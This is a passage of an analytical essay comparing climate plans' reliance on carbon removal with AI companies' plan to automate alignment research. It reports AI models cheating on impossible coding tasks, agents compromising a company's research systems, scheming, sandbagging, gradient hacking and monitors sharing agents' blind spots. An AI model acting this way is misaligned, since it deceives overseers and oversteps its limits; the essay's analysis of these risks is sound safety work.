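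Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues think AI could make them worse because training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. The mistakes may also be unlike human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. And because many agents are copies of the same model, they are likely to share errors that a group of human researchers would not.

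Other sciences recover from such errors when later experiments expose them. In alignment, a company might discover its mistake only after it had deployed a dangerous system. If the agents instead found no solution, the company would know and could stop.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely a misleading assessment is, and their evidence from current models concerns errors that people caught. For example, they cite Claude Opus 4.7, which by default tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Their argument is still persuasive about where benchmark success stops being informative. The August results show that agents can improve a measure people have chosen, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the hardest question to be whether people chose the right measure.

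They see two possible solutions, and neither is ready. One is to train agents on research that people can check and rely on good performance carrying over to research that people cannot check. The other is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work, for example by breaking it into smaller questions or debating its flaws. Existing methods do not handle overlap between pieces of evidence, such as that among the ten studies.

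### Conditions for handing research over

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research well enough to automate it. Progress on some of it can be measured with a number, and much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where experiments expose bad ideas. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can judge it only by thinking about it, as in philosophy. He would automate the experimental work first, then use large amounts of that automated work to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

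One of his suggestions is to train an AI system on the easiest problems and test it on slightly harder ones that people can still check. If it does well, that is evidence about how it will do on problems people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm this last step, because people cannot mark the hardest problems. In the April experiment, which studied a related question, not all of the agents' methods carried over to new kinds of data. On this point the objection seems stronger, though better theories of generalisation could weaken it.

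Carlsmith thinks people could go on supervising AI researchers that are better than they are, intervening only when they find a problem, instead of leaving the research. This more cautious version of the third step requires people to retain some ability to notice problems.

He says success depends on adequate evaluation, dealing with scheming, and enough time and resources. The August experiment achieved adequate evaluation for failures with good benchmarks, but nobody has achieved it for conceptual work.

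Companies would have to prevent scheming, detect it, or get safe and useful research out of agents that are scheming, which Carlsmith finds "quite scary". Detection is currently weak. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary Claude models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Companies therefore cannot yet be confident that the check in the plan's first step works.

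A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks the need for time puts alignment research at a lasting disadvantage. Companies can judge progress in capability by objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and some failures may be permanent. Capability research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. Carlsmith accepts much of this, which is why he also wants companies to be willing to slow down.

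Both companies say they would slow down in some circumstances. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised its research systems. In August it also restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power used for training experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed, so total use barely changed.

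Outsiders can do little to check whether safety research receives the resources it needs. The evaluation group METR planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, as part of an independent assessment published in November 2026. According to Pistillo and colleagues, that check was dropped midway.

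## Where the comparison between carbon removal and automated alignment holds and fails

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) come close to comparing carbon removal with alignment. They worry about AI systems that are very capable and also have a lot of "Property X", a cluster of traits that includes acting independently, planning far ahead and understanding one's own strategic position. They explain the danger with a short analogy to power generation.

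| Power generation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Total generating capacity | How capable the systems are |
| Carbon emissions | How much of Property X they have |
| Perfect carbon capture | A solution to alignment |
| A cap on energy use | A cap on capability |
| A shift to low-carbon sources | A shift to systems with little of Property X |

Each climate measure might fail, so they recommend pursuing carbon capture, low-carbon power and lower consumption together. They likewise want alignment research to continue while AI developers slow down or move towards systems with less of Property X. But capture at a power station prevents emissions rather than removing carbon already emitted, so the analogy leaves out critics' main objection to carbon removal, that it permits emissions now in return for a promise to clean up later.

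Other writers compare climate and AI more broadly. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate professional, draws five lessons for AI safety and lists where the parallels fail. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, does something similar. Resources for the Future's *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* is about public policy. No published work seems to compare the scenarios' reliance on carbon removal with the plan to leave alignment to AI systems, so the comparison below is based on the two cases themselves.

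### Whether the plan works without the technology

If Carlsmith is right that human researchers alone would run out of time, any company that plans to build superintelligence soon is assuming that automated alignment research will work. If that research fails and development continues anyway, superintelligence will arrive before anyone knows how to align it. The 2.6 benchmark depended on BECCS in the same way.

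The AI plan has checkpoints that the climate plan lacked. A government that discovers in 2070 that carbon removal has failed cannot take back the emissions, whereas an AI company assesses each new generation of models before deploying it. If the agents have found no way to align the next model, the company can decline to deploy it. At that point the plan has used up time and money but has not yet done harm. In principle, this makes it a better plan than the climate one.

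The checkpoints help only if the assessment is right and the company is willing to act on it. Companies also use their models internally, for example to write code and run experiments, so some of the risk begins before public release.

### Slower AI development as the counterpart of emission cuts

Critics of carbon removal could point to a proven alternative, since governments already knew how to cut emissions. The counterpart for AI is to develop it more slowly. In some ways this is easier than cutting emissions. It requires no new technology, and the 2023 essay predicts that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, while the climate professional counts only a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter.

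Companies may also be able to take some safety measures now. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, quotes Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably deal with most of the problem. Dahlgren concludes that political will is the main obstacle in both fields.

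However, slowing AI development does less than cutting emissions. Each tonne not emitted contributes lastingly to the target, but a year's delay in AI helps only if people use the year well, for instance to do alignment research or set up regulators. The benefit of delay also depends more on what others do. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if no other country follows, whereas a company that stops on its own may only change who builds the dangerous system.

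A closer counterpart to switching from coal to wind would be to build a different kind of AI. Matteucci and colleagues argue that systems with little of Property X could provide most of the benefits people hope for. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as having little or none of it, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as low to medium. But they expect limits on Property X to have the most effect in areas that need a great deal of autonomy, including autonomous scientific discovery. An automated alignment researcher would need that autonomy, so a company that took this route would have to give up much of the plan to automate alignment research.

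Slowing AI down would also mean giving up more than cutting emissions does. As the climate professional puts it, nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. Clean energy has become cheap enough to win customers who do not care about the climate, but according to the 2023 essay, safe AI will probably never have such an advantage over unsafe AI. This may be too pessimistic, because customers also want AI whose work they can trust. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on evaluating AI work for commercial reasons, but worries that the results may come too late for alignment.

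Critics say the promise of carbon removal makes people less willing to cut emissions, and the promise of automated alignment might likewise make companies less willing to slow down. Carlsmith accepts that the idea could provide "cover" for dangerous development and make people complacent about the work that remains. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes four problems that could make alignment work in general counterproductive. But there is less evidence that the promise of a later solution delays action in AI than in climate policy, where modellers have at least compared scenarios with and without removal. Companies were competing to build more capable AI before they had this plan, and they might have moved just as fast without it.

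### How much of the technology exists

Engineers know how to take a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air and bury it. The problem is scale, since removal by novel methods would have to grow about 1,750-fold by 2050. Much the same processes could be used throughout that growth.

Automated alignment research is already cheap to scale up. In the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips used to train the models. In another run, 12 agents worked for a week on a model about ten times as large as the biggest in the main experiment and reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

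According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, researchers can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, so they have not yet had to oversee a system smarter than themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected but still puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5% or more. The article also quotes the view that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

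Removal therefore has a proven process but very little output, while automated alignment research has plenty of output but no evidence yet that it works on the models that matter most. Defenders of the AI plan can point to a better record of delivery. Novel removal has fallen far short of companies' plans, whereas in three years automated alignment research went from a proposal at OpenAI to AI agents that beat untested human ideas on seven alignment failures. But planners can calculate how fast removal must grow, and nobody can make a similar calculation for alignment because nobody knows how much harder superhuman systems will be to align.

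### Whether continued progress helps

The strongest reason to think the climate precedent is misleading is that a more capable AI model can also be a better alignment researcher. AI companies that keep building more capable models are therefore also building the researchers they plan to use. Burning more coal, by contrast, does not bring carbon removal any closer. Delaying emission cuts uses up the carbon budget, and the only benefit is the money saved, which nobody sets aside for removal.

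Progress also makes the problem harder, however. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to produce work that is harder to evaluate, and to have more ways of misbehaving that researchers need to test for. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up work on capability and one in which it speeds up work on safety. A simple inequality shows why the relative speed matters:

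*Alignment is ready in time if:* A ÷ a ≤ C ÷ c

Here A is the number of years people would need to solve alignment without AI help, C is the number they would need to build a dangerous system, and a and c are how many times faster AI makes each kind of work. Suppose A is 20 years and C is 5. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes two years, but the dangerous system arrives after six months. AI would have to speed up alignment research at least four times as much as capability research for alignment to be solved in time. That would be hard to achieve, because progress in capability is easier to measure and so probably easier to automate.

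A company can change the result by holding back capability work once it has good automated researchers. If competitors held back too, these researchers would have as much time as they needed. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint would remain extremely important even if companies succeeded in automating alignment research.

Emissions from data centres are a special case, because some technology leaders expect AI to solve climate change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted triumphs such as "fixing the climate" (Elsayed-Ali, 2025), and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, as Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to a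 cost-benefit climate model and found that it raises emissions if climate policy stays weak. Warming in 2100 is 0.1°C higher if AI affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, and 0.8°C higher if it resembles an industrial revolution. To cancel its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output by about 28% in the first case and 90% in the second. Such a model cannot predict a breakthrough like cheap fusion power, so AI could still solve the problem. But the barriers may not be technological. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that they are social, economic and political, and Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, calls climate change "a willpower problem". Companies often repeat that AI could cut global emissions by up to 10%, but according to *Misinformation by Omission*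 (2025), a study that Google commissioned in support of the claim does not show how it scaled up from individual projects to the whole world. *Expert Assessment* (2025) warns that faith in such solutions can hinder other climate action. Cutting emissions would also protect the gains from AI. Ye and colleagues find that climate costs cancel a fifth to a quarter of these gains under weak policy, but only 1–4% with the best carbon price.

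### Whether anyone would notice a failure

Companies and governments can miscount carbon removal, but scientists measure the carbon dioxide in the air directly, so missing removals will eventually show up in their measurements. Alignment researchers have no equivalent measurement and have to rely on proxies.

The best defence of proxies is that people often predict behaviour in situations they have never tested. Carlsmith's example is handing a butcher's knife to Bob, someone he knows. He can be confident beforehand that Bob won't stab him, because he has plenty of other evidence about Bob. The August experiment gives this some support, since the agents trained models to do better on benchmarks and the models' scores on open-ended audits rose along with their benchmark scores.

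In the same experiment, however, the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. They needed several benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways, so someone has to understand a failure quite well before agents can fix it. Carlsmith's confidence in Bob similarly depends on Bob being a familiar kind of being.

The evidence can also suddenly become unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training to influence what it becomes. Every study that had assumed this was impossible would be wrong at the same time. They contrast alignment with physics, where most nineteenth-century scientists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That mistake lasted for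 decades but did no great harm, whereas researchers might not have time to correct a similar mistake about a superintelligent system.

Carbon removal has no real counterpart to a solver that cannot be trusted. A storage site can leak, but it does not try to hide the leak. Sellers of removal credits can exaggerate, but buyers can send an auditor with separate instruments to check. When AI checks AI, the auditor may have the same faults as the system it audits. In the August experiment, the agents and the monitors that checked their code for cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitors probably shared any blind spots the agents had.

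A scheming agent could also deliberately withhold good research, which researchers call sandbagging. A company might then conclude that its agents were not capable enough, or that a problem was harder than it was.

In other respects AI researchers are easier to audit than people. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before it saw the results, and did not let it change the text afterwards. A second monitor compared the paper with the code. Companies can also run the same model through thousands of test situations, which they could never do with an employee. These checks should work well against careless errors and crude cheating, but they are much weaker against a capable model that can tell when it is being tested. The plan depends most on AI researchers when the models are most capable.

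### How bad failure would be, and for whom

Most climate damage increases gradually with warming, so even partial success with removal helps. The climate professional regrets that campaigners let people see the 1.5°C limit as a cliff edge, and suspects that debates about when artificial general intelligence will arrive are creating another imaginary cliff. According to the 2023 essay, most harms from AI, such as job losses, spam and automated crime, would also grow gradually, but the point at which AI could escape human control is an exception. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to escape, and in the worst case humanity would not survive it.

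This contrast is not absolute. Melting ice sheets can make some climate damage irreversible on any useful timescale. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, and that detecting misbehaviour is more important than preventing it. If that is right, an alignment failure could do great harm without being irreversible.

How final the loss is determines how sure a planner needs to be. Suppose that relying on a future technology gains G if it works and loses L if it fails, compared with a plan that does not rely on it. Relying on it pays on average only if the chance of failure, p, is small enough:

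*p* < G ÷ (G + L)

If the loss is ten times the gain, p has to be below about 9%, and if it is a thousand times the gain, p has to be below 0.1%. In the earlier example of ten safety studies that shared a doubtful assumption, the remaining chance that the model was scheming was about 9%. A planner might accept that chance for a loss that people could repair, but not for one that could end civilisation. Even the formula is too generous in that case, because it averages over outcomes, and later gains can't make up for a loss that nobody survives.

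The companies' best reply is that p should include only the extra risk their own plan creates. If a less careful competitor would build the system anyway, refusing to build it might not make anyone safer. This argument is much stronger for an AI company than for a country that wants to keep emitting, because each country's emissions add to warming whatever the others do. But every leading company can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all act on it, they bring about the race they use as an excuse.

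The two cases also differ in who makes the plan. Researchers at universities and institutes produced most of the climate scenarios, though companies with a commercial interest sometimes published their own. *Carbon removal hype is becoming a dangerous distraction* (MIT Climate Portal, 2021) describes one that the oil company Shell promoted in 2021, in which warming returned to 1.5°C by 2100 while the world still got a large share of its energy from natural gas, oil and coal. In AI, the companies that profit from more capable systems usually also write the alignment plans, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough.

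Unlike the gambler in Shue's example, an AI executive who misjudged a superintelligent system would face the consequences along with everyone else, perhaps within a few years. This gives AI companies a stronger reason to be careful than politicians in 2010 had to worry about the climate in 2080.

The bet is still unfair to everyone else. Cures and cheaper goods might reach most people, but much of the money would go to the companies and their investors, while everyone would bear the danger. People alive today can object, unlike the unborn, but it is doubtful that they have accepted this particular risk. In an Anthropic survey that the climate professional cites, 27% of respondents were concerned about rogue AI, the lowest share for any worry, compared with 64% for job losses.

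### How much time there is to correct course

Climate scenarios mostly rely on novel carbon removal after 2050, so governments have about 25 years to notice that it is not growing fast enough and to cut emissions faster instead. The AI plan may allow only about two years, judging by the dates OpenAI and Anthropic's Jack Clark have given. The climate case is discouraging because governments had plenty of time and still did not change their plans. Modellers reported in 2009 that the lowest benchmark scenario depended on BECCS, and 17 years later the world still has very few BECCS plants.

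Companies can slow AI faster than governments can cut emissions, because a company can stop a training run in a day, whereas power stations and steelworks last for decades. But stopping one project may not slow a company down overall. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, most of the freed computing power went to experiments with other models.

A warning could also arrive in time. Carlsmith thinks any AI that could take control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as top human experts. If so, there should be some period when companies have the AI researchers they need and still control them. He does not know how long this period would last, and a company would have to recognise it while it was happening.

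Waiting for an obvious warning would be risky. The climate professional notes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor the Pakistan floods of 2022 led to changes in proportion to the problem, and sees the same pattern in reactions to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Many people took the incident as a warning shot, others replied that the safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the test, and news coverage then shifted to other topics.

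### Which climate remedies carry over

Scenario users could easily miss how much a result depended on carbon removal, because nobody required them to repeat the modellers' warnings. AI companies have been more open about the uncertainty in their plan to automate alignment research. But *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticizes company roadmaps for never calling the plan dangerously risky or saying that the company would rather coordinate to slow down. Anthropic's willingness to pause under some conditions partly addresses this criticism.

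A fuller statement, published with each new generation of models, would list the research results that the next generation's safety depends on but that nobody has produced yet, and explain what the company will do if they do not arrive. The weakness of this remedy is that reliance on alignment research has no unit of measurement. If a scenario needs 577 billion tonnes of novel removal, outsiders can compare that number with what the industry can do. Even if a company fully described its reliance on future research, outsiders would struggle to judge how far it was from having what it needed.

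An AI company could set its pace on the assumption that automated alignment research will fail, just as emissions can be cut in case carbon removal fails. It would train a more capable model only when people could use methods that already work to show that the model was safe, and it would speed up only after automated research had produced results that people had checked. Even if automated research failed to solve alignment, AI agents could gather evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in the time available, which Carlsmith thinks could help motivate a stronger response.

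This remedy suits a government better than a company, because a government that cuts emissions early gets some benefit even if others do nothing, while a company that slows down needs its competitors to slow down too. Carlsmith thinks it is unwise to count on a long global pause.

Slowing AI could also be a mistake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that if AI behaves like earlier technologies, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse, and that governments should put resilience first. The climate professional suggests looking for preparations that make sense whichever prediction is right. Independent testing of models is a good candidate, since it would be useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous. Resilience alone would help little against a system that people could no longer control, so it can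 only be part of the preparation.

Separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal stop promises of removal from hiding a lack of cuts. An AI company could similarly divide each safety report into what it has shown about the model it is releasing and what it expects future research to show, and count only the first part towards a decision to deploy. It could also publish how much computing power it uses for safety research and for capability research, and let outsiders check the figures.

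Chen and colleagues applied a similar principle on a small scale by making the whole score zero if any benchmark score was zero. A safety report could follow the same rule, so that strong results on well-understood failures would not make up for having no evidence about scheming.

The two accounts would be hard to separate, however, because an automated alignment researcher is also an automated capability researcher. BECCS causes a similar problem in climate accounts, since it both removes carbon dioxide and supplies energy. Accountants can measure the tonnes of carbon dioxide a plant removes separately from the megawatt-hours it generates, but nobody has an agreed way to divide a research agent's work between alignment and capabilities. A company could therefore label almost any improvement to its agents as an investment in safety.

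Double counting is less of a problem in AI alignment than in carbon removal. Two companies can't both be right in claiming the same tonne of removal, but they can both rely on the same alignment method, as long as whoever discovers it shares it and it works on both companies' models. This gives governments a reason to require companies to publish alignment research, even if capability research can stay secret.

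*Funding what the plan relies on.* Climate policy came to depend on billions of tonnes of removal without creating an industry to provide it. Early alignment research looked similar. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated in 2023 that OpenAI had about seven researchers on its scalable alignment team, out of about 400 staff, or less than 2%. (This was one team, so it understates the company's work on safety.)

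The AI companies have since avoided the climate plan's worst mistake in one respect, because commercial competition pays for better research agents whether or not anyone wants them for alignment. The neglected part is the work that would show whether the agents' alignment research can be trusted. Carlsmith worries that alignment is such a young field that there are few good examples to train agents on and few experts to judge their work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several tests that companies or governments could fund now:

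- Give agents the records of a research project that people have already finished, and compare how they continue it with what the people did.
- Have non-experts judge difficult research with the help of an oversight method, and let experts check whether they judged correctly.
- Have one group plant errors in a collection of research papers with the help of AI, and see whether another group can find them.

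Money may help less with alignment than with carbon removal. At $200 a tonne, a government can work out roughly how much removal a billion dollars will buy, and it can pay after the tonne is in the ground. Nobody knows how much research it would take to align a superintelligent system, or whether more of the current kind would ever be enough. Paying for results would also reward progress on whatever people had chosen to measure, which AI agents already handle well. Some safety funding may also speed up capability work, though Carlsmith is not very worried about this because companies already spend so much on capability that the safety field would add little.
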